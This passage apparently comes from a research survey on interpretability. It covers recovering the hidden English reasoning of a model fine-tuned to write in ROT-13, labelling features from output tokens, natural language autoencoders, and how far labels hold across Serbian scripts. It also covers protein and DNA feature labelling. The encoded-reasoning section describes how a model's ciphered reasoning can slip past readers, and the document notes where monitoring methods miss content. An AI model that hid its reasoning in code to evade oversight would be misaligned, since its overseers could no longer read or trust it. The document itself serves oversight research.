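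The fine-tuned model's last layer has to produce ROT-13, but some layers earlier, the most likely token was often the English word that the model was about to finish writing in code. For instance, while the model wrote "Ebbfriryg", the lens could show "Roosevelt". Fang and Marks calculated the probability, at every layer, that the lens gave the correct English translation of each encoded word. This probability was low at layer 40, peaked around layer 58 of 80, and fell again in the layers closer to the encoded output.

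In the printed examples for a question about the president in 1905, layer 40 gives a jumble of word fragments, foreign words and bits of code, in which "Roosevelt" and "New York" occasionally appear. Layer 60 gives a broken but recognisable line of reasoning about Theodore Roosevelt, New York and Albany.

Fang and Marks then built an automatic process that reconstructs the reasoning without knowing the cipher:

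1. The model answers a question, and the software saves its activations.
2. The logit lens gives the most likely token at each position, and the software drops repeated words.
3. A small model, Llama 8B, receives the result as a "corrupted" transcript and rewrites it as a normal English paragraph.
4. A larger model, Llama 70B, compares the paragraph with the true reasoning and rates the similarity from 0 to 10.

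Paragraphs from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging layers 54 to 62 barely helped. Keeping only the layer 58 tokens whose logits passed a threshold clearly improved the results. For the 1905 question, the filtered transcript begins "so figure out capital city state where US president 190 was born". This contains almost everything needed, but the filter has removed the last digit of the year.

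The rewriting step also introduces errors. For a question about the US secretary of state in 2009, the true reasoning was that Hillary Clinton held the post under Barack Obama. The lens transcript contained both names and the fragment "Cond". Llama 8B apparently took this for Condoleezza Rice, Clinton's predecessor, and wrote that she served under George W. Bush. Later in the paragraph it named Clinton as secretary of state, and it still reached the right answer, Springfield. In another case it added Sally Ride's year of birth, which was correct but not in the transcript. Readers can rely on these paragraphs for the general course of the reasoning but should check names and dates against the raw tokens.

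The researchers also tried activation probes. They recorded the model's activation vector for a phrase such as "Sally Ride" in English, then checked where its activations during encoded reasoning resembled that vector. The resemblance peaked where the encoded text mentioned her, and the method worked best around layer 20. Probes can confirm a suspicion but can't produce a transcript, because the researcher must already know what to look for.

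The experiment shows that a model can write text that looks like nonsense while its activations carry the meaning in a form that a simple method can turn back into English. This could help label features that fire on encoded text, because an explainer given the lens's words alongside each activating example might label a feature that it could not identify from the text alone.

There is good reason to doubt that this would work everywhere, because ROT-13 is a very simple cipher and the model learned it from translations of its own English reasoning. Fang and Marks acknowledge that their light fine-tuning may have left most of the original activation space intact. They also left the unembedding matrix unchanged. Under those conditions, the easiest thing to learn may have been to keep reasoning in English and convert each word at the end. A model that developed a code during reinforcement learning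 might not reason in English first.

The setting also differs from feature labelling, where the model reads the activating examples. Here the model was writing coded text and already represented what it was about to say. A model may process a base64 string in a web page without representing what it decodes to. Fang and Marks used no sparse autoencoder, so their results include no feature labels.

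### Labels based on what a feature does

Gur-Arieh and colleagues apply a similar idea to individual features. Their simpler method, VocabProj, calculates a feature's logit weights and gives the explainer the 50 tokens with the highest weights and the 50 with the lowest. Their other method, TokenChange, sets the feature to a high value while the model processes 32 random prompts, then lists the tokens whose logits change most. Neither method needs text on which the feature was active.

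The researchers tested whether labels predicted a feature's inputs and its effects. For the inputs, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five that should not. The label passed if the first group activated the feature more on average. For the effects, the researchers amplified the feature while the model generated text. A judge had to use the label to distinguish that text from two other sets, each generated while amplifying a random feature, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

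Labels from activating examples were better at predicting which inputs activate a feature, while labels from output tokens, such as VocabProj labels, better predicted the feature's effects. For one group of Gemma 2 features, VocabProj labels passed the effects test 56.5% of the time, compared with 49.2% for labels from examples. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, labels from examples passed the input test 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for VocabProj labels. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence generally worked best.

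The two kinds of label often differ. The researchers compared the labels of 100 features by hand, and only 41 had similar labels from both methods. For 23 features, the output label was a more general version of the other label. For another 23, the two labels described different aspects that made sense together, and for 13 they had no clear connection. A second label would help in cases like the month feature, which has Greek and Finnish endings among its likely tokens.

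Output tokens can also help with features that have no examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma 2 features that Neuronpedia listed as never active and built prompts from their output tokens and labels. The prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results, but only 9.1% of those in the MLP layers, which contain the model's neurons. In most of the successful cases, the prompt was just a start-of-text marker and one token. Activating a feature this way shows that it can be active, but is weak evidence of what it normally responds to.

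For the encoded-ASCII feature of Bricken and colleagues, however, output tokens would have shown only the format, because the feature promotes base64 fragments just as the other base64 features do. Encoded English is followed by more encoded English, so the model should predict more base64 rather than plain text. Decoding the fragments doesn't help much, because two base64 characters hold only 12 bits, enough for at most one complete letter.

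TokenChange would probably produce the same fragments, since amplifying the feature should make the model write more base64. Combining both kinds of evidence might even strengthen the vague label, because both the examples and the predicted tokens look like base64. The input test would probably not catch the mistake. If Gemini received the label "base64 strings", it might well encode a few ordinary phrases as its examples. These would activate the feature and plain English sentences would not, so the label would pass.

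Unlike the content of the base64 text, the ROT-13 reasoning could be read because the researchers looked at the model's middle layers. These still held English, although the fine-tuned model's final output was as unreadable as base64. The base64 features come from a one-layer model, which had no later layer to convert English into code. In a larger model, the logit lens might reveal the content of base64 text at some middle layer, but Fang and Marks did not test this.

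### Natural language autoencoders

All the methods so far rely on text or on lists of tokens. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a language model to describe activations directly. Their system has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activation vector from a single token and writes a description *z*. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training minimises the error between the two:

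$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \text{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2, \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(\mathbf{h})$$

AV is the verbalizer, AR is the reconstructor, and **h** is the original vector. The goal is the same as in a sparse autoencoder, but an English paragraph replaces the list of feature strengths, so there is no separate labelling step. The finished systems account for 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

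This approach can reveal information that isn't visible in the text. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript where it answered in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The researchers later found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. An explainer given only the English prompt would have had little reason to mention Russian.

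The descriptions also contain many false details, and this did not improve with training. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. For encoded text, the general theme might be enough, because "English source code" would be a better label than "base64 strings" even if every detail about the code were wrong.

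Some critics doubt that accurate reconstruction means good description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an earlier system by Chalnev whose descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple classifiers trained on the same activations were better at telling what kind of text they came from. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the same problem in its title. The problem would be especially likely with encoded text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observe that descriptions sometimes quote the input word for word, and a description that only copied a base64 string could help the reconstructor a great deal without telling a human reader anything new.

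The training method might also pass the explainer's weakness on to the verbalizer. Before the main training, the verbalizer learns from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text up to each token. If Claude summarises an encoded passage as "a base64 string", the verbalizer starts out giving the same vague description, and only the later reconstruction training could make it more specific. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report a test on encoded text.

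*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations on English essays reveal the writer's native language, which is one of nine. As a check, it also asks the model directly, phrasing the question 32 ways. Researchers could adapt this design to encoded text by giving the model base64 strings with known contents and comparing its answers about them with what descriptions of its activations reveal. To label a feature this way, they would also have to collect descriptions from many tokens on which the feature is active and find what the descriptions have in common, because each one covers everything in an activation vector and not a single feature.

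## Serbian in two scripts: labels tested on the same sentences

An explainer can read all its examples correctly and still write a misleading label. If a feature's strongest examples are English passages about disease, "diseases" is a fair label, but a researcher can't tell from it whether the feature is active on the same passages in Serbian. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this by giving a model the same sentences in English, Russian, and Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic script. Features that were active on a sentence in English and Russian were often inactive on it in Serbian, more often in Cyrillic than in Latin.

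### Why Serbian suits the test

Serbian speakers use both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and each Cyrillic letter has a fixed Latin equivalent. The word књига ("book") becomes "knjiga", with "nj" in place of the single letter њ. Software can convert a whole text this way without changing the words, so any difference in a model's response must come from the script. Translating from English into Russian changes the language and wording as well as the script.

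Few other languages offer such a clean comparison. Hindi and Urdu are closely related and use different scripts, but their vocabularies differ and no simple rule converts one script into the other. The earlier paper *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) described the Serbian mapping as near-perfect. Converting Latin to Cyrillic is slightly harder because "nj" sometimes stands for two separate letters. The later experiment avoided this problem by converting only from Cyrillic to Latin.

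The model receives different tokens for the same Serbian words depending on the script. Gemma's tokenizer uses 1.98 tokens per word for the sentences in Latin letters and 2.26 for the same sentences in Cyrillic, compared with 1.24 for English.

### The sentences, the features and their labels

Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of sentences with professional translations into many languages. About a hundred each came from Wikinews, Wikibooks and Wikivoyage. The Russian and Serbian Cyrillic translations came from FLORES+, and software produced the Serbian Latin version. Each sentence also had a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length. With all of these in four language-script variants, there were 3,600 texts.

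Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases and translated them into Russian and Serbian. Two native speakers of each language then checked whether the paraphrases kept the meaning and sounded natural. They accepted 96.0% of the English paraphrases and 90.7% of the Russian ones, but only 70.7% of the Serbian ones. They corrected the rest, usually by changing one to three words. The rougher Serbian paraphrases matter little for the main results, which use the professional Serbian translations.

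The model was Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers. The features came from Gemma Scope 2, a public set of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 3 models, with 16,384 features per layer. Karne recorded only the features active on the last token of each text.

These autoencoders use a function called JumpReLU, which sets a feature's strength to zero unless it passes a threshold learned for that feature, so any strength above zero is already substantial. At layer 31, the median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold and would have had to lose about 40% of its strength to become inactive. However, 11.6% of active features were within 10% of their thresholds, so a slight weakening would make them inactive.

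The labels came from Neuronpedia, which had them for layers 16, 31, 40 and 53. Karne used one set by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and another by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the site's default explainer. The figures below are for the Claude labels unless stated otherwise.

### How much the active features overlap

Before testing labels, Karne measured how far two versions of a sentence activate the same features. The measure was Jaccard overlap, the number of features active on both texts divided by the number active on at least one:

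$$J(s, s') = \frac{|F(s) \cap F(s')|}{|F(s) \cup F(s')|}$$

Here *F*(*s*) is the set of features active on the last token of text *s*. If one text activates features 2, 5, 9 and 14, and another activates 5, 9, 14, 20 and 31, they share three of the six distinct features, so the overlap is 0.5. The overlap ranges from 0 for sets with no features in common to 1 for identical sets.

| Texts compared | What differs | Average overlap |
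|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | script | 0.73 |
| English original and English paraphrase | wording | 0.66 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | language | 0.50 |
| English original and Russian paraphrase | script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English original and unrelated Russian sentence | all of these and meaning | 0.13 |

At layer 31 the average text activated about 22 features. For two texts with 22 features each, an overlap of 0.73 means about 19 shared features, 0.39 means about 12, and 0.13 means about 5. The English and Russian versions of a sentence therefore share far more features than expected by chance. Their overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and declined towards the output.

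Most of the sentences Karne prints end in a full stop or a closing quotation mark, so the last token is often the same in every version. This could raise the overlap between any two texts, including unrelated sentences, but the overlap between unrelated sentences was only 0.13.

Karne's earlier paper had found a similar pattern with 30 sentences and larger dictionaries of 65,536 features. Averaged over five Gemma models, the overlap between the two Serbian scripts was 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated Serbian sentences. It rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest. The paper concluded that features respond more to meaning than to spelling. That is encouraging for anyone who relies on labels, but overlap is measured across a whole set of features, so it can be high even when the one feature a researcher is watching fires on only one of the scripts.

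### How the miss rate works

To test individual features, Karne looked for feature-sentence pairs where the feature was active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. These texts share no script, language or wording, so a feature active on both probably responds to something in the content.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then discarded the labels that did not describe content, since a feature labelled "Cyrillic characters", for example, should be inactive on Latin text. This step removed 1,744 of 5,238 labels, mostly ones about spelling, formatting or particular tokens.

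The miss rate is the share of the remaining pairs in which the feature is inactive on another version of the same sentence:

$$M(v) = \frac{|\{(i, s) \in P : a_i(s_v) = 0\}|}{|P|}$$

*P* is the set of feature-sentence pairs, *v* is the version under test, and *a*ᵢ(*s*ᵥ) is the strength of feature *i* on the last token of sentence *s* in that version. Suppose a disease feature qualifies on four sentences and an airport feature on six, so *P* has ten pairs. If the feature is inactive in three of those pairs when the sentence is in Serbian Cyrillic, the miss rate for Cyrillic is 30%.

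One of the real pairs consists of feature 4327 at layer 40 and a sentence about the visually impaired Polish skier Maciej Krezel. Claude labelled the feature "Olympic athletes", and Gemini labelled it "Olympic athletes and comebacks". The feature was active on the sentence in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic, so the pair counts as a success for Latin and a miss for Cyrillic. The two Serbian versions contain the same words, so a poor translation can't explain the difference.

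Some features miss the Latin version of a sentence rather than the Cyrillic one. A feature labelled "diseases and conditions" was active on a sentence about infectious diseases in Cyrillic but not in Latin. Features miss the Cyrillic version more often, but this difference appears only when many pairs are counted together.

### Results at four layers

| Layer | English paraphrase (%) | Russian original (%) | Serbian Latin (%) | Serbian Cyrillic (%) | Cyrillic rate ÷ Latin rate (95% interval) |
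|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 1.02 (0.91–1.12) |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 | 1.11 (1.01–1.19) |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 | 1.17 (1.09–1.26) |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 | 1.35 (1.23–1.49) |

At layer 16, results for the two Serbian scripts were nearly equal, and English was only slightly better. At layer 53, the miss rate was 7.3% for English paraphrases, 15.4% for Russian and 30.1% for Serbian, averaged over the two scripts. Of the 1,392 pairs at that layer, which came from 555 features, about 357 failed in Latin script and about 482 in Cyrillic.

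Karne says misses were up to four times as common in Serbian as in English. That is correct for layer 53, but the Serbian rate was only about twice the Russian rate. English is the only language that improved steadily with depth. Karne considers this improvement a new observation and doesn't claim to explain it.

Each layer has its own dictionary, so the table compares different features and does not follow the same ones through the model. The features at layer 16 were also less selective, as they were active on about 22% of unrelated English sentences, compared with about 5% at layer 53. Such features will be active on some Serbian versions by chance, which hides some of the misses at early layers and may explain part of the apparent rise in Serbian misses.

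The other checks mostly agree with the main result:

- With Gemini's labels, the ratio of Cyrillic to Latin misses at layer 53 was 1.36, almost the same as with Claude's.
- Serbian paraphrases had similar miss rates to the professional translations (24.8% in Latin and 33.6% in Cyrillic at layer 53), so the result doesn't depend on one translator's wording.
- The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 missed 32.6% of Serbian versions at the deepest layer tested. The 1-billion-parameter model missed 53.8%, nine times its English rate of 5.9%.
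- The Cyrillic rate was higher in every topic group, by 14% to 23%.

Karne takes the topic result as evidence that proper names don't cause the gap, since it also appears in groups with few names, such as science and travel. This is less convincing for travel, because one of the printed travel sentences mentions the Loire, the Rhine, the Danube and the Erie Canal. Foreign names often look more like their English forms in Serbian Latin than in Cyrillic, so names might still give Latin an advantage.

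### Whether the label or the feature failed

A label is wrong if it misdescribes the examples that the explainer read. Even a label that describes them correctly can have an unstated range, meaning that the feature responds less reliably to the same content in another form. A researcher can find a wrong label by reading a few more of the feature's English examples, but these won't reveal an unstated range because the label fits all of them.

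Karne argues that the main problem with the labels in this study is that they don't state a range. To check, he inspected 60 of the Serbian misses, 15 from each layer. In 55 of them, the label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples, so the explainer had usually interpreted those examples well.

He also asked whether the labelled concept was present in the sentence that the feature had missed. It was clearly present in 25 cases, partly present in 10, and absent in 25. In the cases where it was absent, the label gave no reason to expect the feature to be active in any language.

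In one printed example, a feature labelled "airport" did not fire on the Cyrillic version of a sentence saying that Timbuktu has an airport. The label fits the sentence but does not state the range of text on which the feature fires. In another, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" did not fire on a sentence about negotiators and the unclear demands of some prisoners. That sentence has little to do with preparedness, yet the feature was active on it in English and Russian. The feature may respond to crises more broadly, in which case the label is too narrow. The label "Olympic athletes" falls between these two cases, since its example sentence is about a visually impaired skier, who would compete in the Paralympics.

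The miss rates therefore overstate how often the labels made a false prediction about Serbian. Correcting them would require the same check on a sample of successes, but Karne inspected only misses. He also worked alone and could see which layer and script each case came from. With 60 cases, the share of misses in which the concept was at least partly present could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 70%.

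The labels have little influence on the miss rates because they only decide which features enter the pool. This is also why two explainers with different labels gave almost the same result. Karne repeated the calculation without filtering by label and found similar ratios between the scripts. The gap comes from the features, and it becomes a labelling problem when someone assumes that a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fires on mentions of Olympic athletes in every language.

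A more capable explainer would not have solved this problem, unlike the one with encoded text. Even if Claude had read Serbian perfectly, the sentences where the feature was inactive would have provided no activating examples. The label fails to mention languages in which the feature is less dependable, whereas the Greek and Finnish month endings on Neuronpedia suggested a label that omits languages in which its feature may be active.

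### How far the comparison can be trusted

Karne's selection method probably makes the gap between Serbian and the other two languages look larger than it is. Karne selected features that were active on one English and one Russian version of a sentence, without testing them on Serbian. This makes the features more likely to be active on a second English or Russian version of that sentence, but doesn't do the same for a Serbian version.

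Karne calls the selection conservative, because features not shown to respond across languages would probably miss Serbian even more often. The measured Serbian miss rate may therefore be lower than the rate for features in general, and the gap to English and Russian may still be inflated. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is the best evidence in the study because it avoids this problem, since neither script was used to select the features.

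Testing only the last token is a bigger limitation for anyone who wants to use the numbers. The "Olympic athletes" feature might be active on the Cyrillic word for "skier" but inactive by the full stop, which would count as a miss. The labels don't specify that a feature should be active at the end of a sentence, and a monitoring system would normally check every token, so it would probably miss less than these rates suggest.

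Karne tried two alternatives to using the last token when measuring overlap. Taking each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text gave an overlap near 1 for every comparison, and averaging over tokens gave results that varied erratically between layers. He therefore had good reason to use the last token for comparing sets of features, but he reports no miss rates for the other two methods.

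Another feature may also activate when the first is inactive. Neuronpedia lists a feature labelled "Serbian/Croatian context" for the instruction-tuned version of the same model, so some features respond to the language itself, and others might respond to a subject only in that language. A miss means that one feature was inactive, but the model may still have represented the sentence as being about a skier.

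This possibility is harder to dismiss because Karne tested labels only on dictionaries of 16,384 features. He repeated the overlap measurements with 262,144 features and with Llama 3.1 8B, and the comparisons ranked in much the same order. But feature splitting could divide a general disease feature into versions for different languages, which would raise each version's miss rate without any loss of knowledge in the model.

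### Whether scarce training text explains the misses

Karne suggests that features are less reliable for forms of text that the model saw less often in training. He cites Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which is around 45% English, 5–6% Russian and about 0.2% Serbian. Averaged over the four layers, miss rates are higher for the languages with smaller shares, at 10.1% for English, 15.3% for Russian, 22.2% for Serbian Latin and 26.1% for Serbian Cyrillic.

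These shares describe the web, so they are only a rough guide to the data Google used to train Gemma. Common Crawl calculates them by running a language detector on HTML pages and counting each page under its main language. The detector can handle a language written in several scripts, such as Uzbek in Arabic, Cyrillic or Latin letters, but it was not trained for every language it defines, according to Sebastian (2023) in *Doubt about supported languages in CC*, a reply on Common Crawl's mailing list. A single figure for Serbian also doesn't show how much of the text is in each script.

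The explanation depends on that division. Karne's earlier paper said that Serbian speakers use the two scripts about equally and that both appear in any large training corpus. The later paper says that Serbian is more often written in Latin script online. It cites the registry for Serbian internet domains, but the listed source is a news item from 2016, so the figures are old. Croatian and Bosnian may matter too. Both are very close to Serbian and normally use Latin letters, so a model has probably seen far more text resembling Serbian Latin than the 0.2% figure implies.

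Tokenization is another possible explanation for the miss rates. English has the fewest tokens per word, followed by Russian, Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic, and the miss rates follow the same order. Karne checked whether sentences with a larger difference in token count between the scripts had less feature overlap. The correlation was −0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. Token counts are therefore an unlikely cause of the differences in overlap, but he didn't run the same check on misses. The two explanations are also hard to separate, because common text gets longer tokens and so fewer of them per word.

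Scarcity alone doesn't explain why the scripts were equal at layer 16 and diverged later. Karne suggests that deeper layers represent text in a way more closely tied to its form as they prepare to predict the next token, but acknowledges that he can't establish this. Results from four forms of text and one model family are enough to suggest a link with training data. To test that link, researchers could train small models on the same Serbian text with different proportions of Cyrillic and see whether the gap between the scripts changes.

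### Two proposed remedies

Karne proposes, without having tested either idea, that labelling software could draw its activating examples from several languages or flag features that respond inconsistently to equivalent texts.

More varied examples would help with labels that are too narrow, because they would include more of what activates the feature. They might do little for labels that omit the feature's limits. At layer 53, features were still active on about 70% of the Serbian versions, so the software could easily find Serbian examples for many of them. If the examples fit the label "Olympic athletes" in English, Russian and Serbian, the explainer would be even less likely to mention a limit, because activating examples never include sentences on which the feature was inactive.

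Flagging inconsistent features addresses the misses directly, but it requires parallel text (the same content in several languages). Random web text is a poor substitute because, if one page in 500 is in Serbian, a test on 100 random passages will usually include no Serbian. With parallel text, a directory could show a miss rate for each language beside the label. Someone planning to monitor Serbian text with the feature labeled "diseases and conditions" would then know how often to expect it to miss.

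## DNA and protein features: labels that need specialist knowledge

To find out what a stretch of DNA does, a reader has to know the biology or look the sequence up, because no decoder can turn it into English. How much this matters for labelling depends on how specific the feature is. "DNA sequence" is an accurate label for the DNA feature in the same dictionary as the three base64 features.

### A DNA feature that is easy to label

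Feature A/1/2937 fires on long uppercase strings of A, T, C and G, the letters for the four building blocks of DNA. As with base64, Bricken and colleagues checked the feature against a simple rule, which scores how likely a string is to be a random sequence of these letters. They applied the rule to at least two tokens at a time, because a single token such as CAT also occurs in other contexts. The rule's score, converted to yes or no, had a correlation of 0.8 with the strength of the feature's activation. Similar rules had correlations of 0.74 for the Arabic feature and 0.55 for a Hebrew one.

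Where the rule and the feature differed, the feature was nearly always right. The rule didn't match "TGG AGT" because of the space. The feature was also active on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", where 5' marks one end of a DNA strand. The punctuation isn't DNA, but DNA follows it, and the model predicted the next letters less well when the researchers switched the feature off. In one case the feature was inactive on DNA that the rule matched, but it became active on the next token.

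An explainer could write this label just by recognising the four letters. But the rule treats DNA as random, so the test couldn't have shown whether the feature fires more on particular genes or organisms. Nothing suggests that it does, and no other feature in that dictionary is specific to DNA. If a larger dictionary had separate features for bacterial and human genes, an explainer without a reference database would probably label each one "DNA sequence".

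Evo 2, a language model trained on DNA, has a feature of this finer kind, f/19746, which its developers linked to prophages (virus genomes that have become part of a bacterium's DNA). *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested the feature on many genomes. It was cleanly active in the prophage regions of some genomes, but noisy or active elsewhere in others. As a prophage detector it scored 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier built on the same model. So even a label that takes expertise to write can have unstated limits on where it holds, as the labels tested on Serbian did.

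### Matching protein features to a database

Nearly every feature in a protein language model takes specialist knowledge to label. These models learn from protein sequences, in which each letter stands for one amino acid. Part of insulin's sequence, for example, is MALWMRLLPLLA. The best-studied model, ESM-2, learns by predicting hidden amino acids. Its features may respond to a place where a protein binds a metal or to one turn of a helix, and most readers can't recognize either from the letters alone.

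Biologists have recorded much of what they know about proteins in public databases. Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of the UniProt database, lists which positions in a protein bind other molecules, form helices or belong to a domain (a section with its own structure or function). Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, used it to label features of the smallest ESM-2 model, with 10,240 features for each of its six layers. They compared each feature with 433 database concepts as follows:

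1. They took 50,000 proteins and converted the annotations into a yes or no for every amino acid, such as whether it belongs to a zinc finger.
2. They converted the feature's strengths into yes or no as well, at five different thresholds.
3. They calculated precision, the share of active positions that have the annotation, and recall, the share of annotated domains in which the feature is active at least once.
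4. They combined the two into an F1 score and kept the best threshold.

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A feature matched a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5 on one half of the proteins and again on the other half. The second check matters because searching 433 concepts and five thresholds will produce some matches by luck.

Recall counts whole domains because many features are much narrower than the database's categories. One feature is active on just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is perfect, but it covers only 1.1% of the amino acids in these domains, so counting amino acids would give it an F1 score of about 0.02. Counting domains raises both its recall and its F1 score to 1. This correction is reasonable, but the feature's label is still "tyrosine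 recombinase", which doesn't explain what is special about the two positions.

A matched label can also be narrower than the feature. Simon and Zou describe three features that matched the same concept, a barrel-shaped domain in proteins called TonB-dependent receptors. One, with an F1 score of 0.998, was specific to these receptors. The other two, at 0.793 and 0.611, also responded to similar barrels in other proteins. A score above 0.5 therefore doesn't establish that a feature responds to exactly what the concept covers.

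### How many features get a label

Simon and Zou report that Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20% of features across the layers. Their abstract reports up to 2,548 features in one layer, which would be 25%. Their methods section describes counting feature–concept pairs, so the larger number may include some features more than once.

Other studies report very different shares, largely because they set different standards for a label. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, studied the same ESM-2 model with dictionaries of the same size. They counted a feature as labelled if its link to an annotation was stronger than chance after correcting for the number of tests. Their annotations covered database entries, short sequence patterns, position in the protein and the local shape of its backbone. *RumiFold* (2026)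 matched features of a protein-folding model to more than 9,000 Swiss-Prot concepts. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that a group of GPT-5 agents had described every feature in a dictionary for ESMC, another protein model.

| Study | Basis for the label | Features labelled |
|---|---|---|
| *RumiFold* | match to a Swiss-Prot concept | 13.7% |
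| Simon and Zou | Swiss-Prot match with F1 above 0.5 | under 20% |
| Setlur and colleagues | statistical link to a protein's InterPro entries | about 56% |
| Setlur and colleagues | statistical link to any kind of annotation | 87–95% |
| *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* | description by GPT-5 | 100% |

InterPro, in the third row, is a database that combines several catalogues of protein families and domains. The 87–95% figure is not the share of features that researchers now understand. Setlur and colleagues point out that a statistically significant link may still predict the feature poorly. A typical feature is active on about 1% of the amino acids in a protein, so a classifier can beat chance by a wide margin and still be wrong most of the times it predicts that the feature is active.

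GPT-5 described every feature, but this is also weak evidence of understanding, because an explainer can always write something. Eleven of the 14 description categories, such as binding sites and structural motifs, account for 16,113 of the 16,384 features. That leaves at most 271 features, or 1.7%, for any category like "unknown", which seems very few given that a strict database match typically fails for four features in five.

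### Giving the explainer the annotations

Simon and Zou also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet label 1,200 randomly selected features. Claude would have had little to go on from the amino acids alone, so they gave it a table in which each row listed a protein's Swiss-Prot record, the feature's highest activation in that protein, and the positions and amino acids where it was active. The records include fields that were unsuitable for the automatic matching, such as the protein's name and a written description of its function. The table covered proteins in which the feature had strong, weak and no activation, so Claude could also see what did not activate it.

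For example, feature 9047 in layer 4 had no match among the Swiss-Prot concepts. It fired most strongly on glycosyltransferases (enzymes that transfer sugar molecules), especially those that build glycogen. Within these enzymes, it usually fired on the amino acids glycine, alanine or proline between positions 280 and 450, often at the site that binds a sugar attached to a nucleotide. It fired at medium strength on other enzymes with similar binding sites, and did not fire on proteins that don't bind sugars or nucleotides.

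Using this table, Claude wrote that the feature is active on conserved glycine, alanine or proline residues in the nucleotide-sugar binding domains of glycosyltransferases. ("Conserved" means that evolution has kept these amino acids the same in related proteins.) The enzyme family in the label comes from the table's protein names and descriptions, the amino acids from the active positions, and the binding site from the annotations that some of the proteins had.

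To test the labels, Simon and Zou gave Claude the records of other proteins without their activations and asked it to predict the feature's highest activation in each. The correlation between predicted and real values was 0.80 for feature 9047, and the median across all tested features was 0.72. Predictions were hardly more accurate for features that closely matched a Swiss-Prot concept (the correlation between closeness of match and prediction accuracy was 0.11), so the written descriptions were useful for features that the matching had missed.

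This test checks only part of the label. Claude predicted one number per protein, so it could do well by spotting "glycosyltransferase" in the record even if the label was wrong about the amino acids or binding site. The median also leaves out the rarest features, because each feature needed at least 20 proteins that activated it strongly.

### Checking each claim in a label

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the parts of a label separately. They used Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a one-sentence description of each feature. A description such as "fires on zinc-coordination residues" makes two claims: which amino acids activate the feature, and in what context. Zinc mostly binds to cysteine and histidine, so any feature for cysteine will be active at zinc sites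 more often than a random position would be. To avoid giving credit for this, the researchers calculated enrichment only among the amino acids that the description named:

$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{P(\text{zinc site} \mid \text{feature active, cysteine or histidine})}{P(\text{zinc site} \mid \text{cysteine or histidine})}$$

If 20% of the cysteines and histidines that activate the feature were zinc sites, compared with 2% of all cysteines and histidines, the enrichment would be 10. The four real zinc features had enrichments between 6 and 13.

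Jedryszek and Crook tested 17 descriptions. All were right about the amino acids, which is unsurprising because Claude had seen them highlighted. The claim about context held up in 11 of the 16 cases where it could be tested. Most of the failures involved features that responded, at least weakly, to many occurrences of one amino acid. Only two of the six such features with a testable context passed. Claude had also seen nearby database annotations, and for these features it may have included a coincidence in the label. The sample is small, and Jedryszek and Crook note that some checks failed only because there was too little data.

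They had chosen the 17 features with an intruder test, which Paulo and Belrose (2025) developed for text models in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. A judge sees four passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. The judge needs no label, so the test can find a consistent feature that nobody has managed to describe. With proteins, though, Claude did slightly worse than a simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids (34.3% correct against 36.3%, with 20% expected from guessing). A feature that responds to a real pattern in the protein's structure could therefore fail this test.

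The judge's accuracy also depended on how long its answers could be. Jedryszek and Crook tested it on 20 control features, each for a single amino acid. Its accuracy was 17% when they limited answers to 16 tokens and 97% when they allowed 512, so the shorter limit would have made simple features look uninterpretable.

### What an unmatched feature might be

Some unmatched features are easy to explain. Simon and Zou counted features for a single amino acid, such as glycine, separately from the Swiss-Prot concepts, and a reader can label these without a database. Features for rare concepts could not match either, because the comparison left out concepts with too few examples. The remaining features have three main possible explanations, and each requires different evidence.

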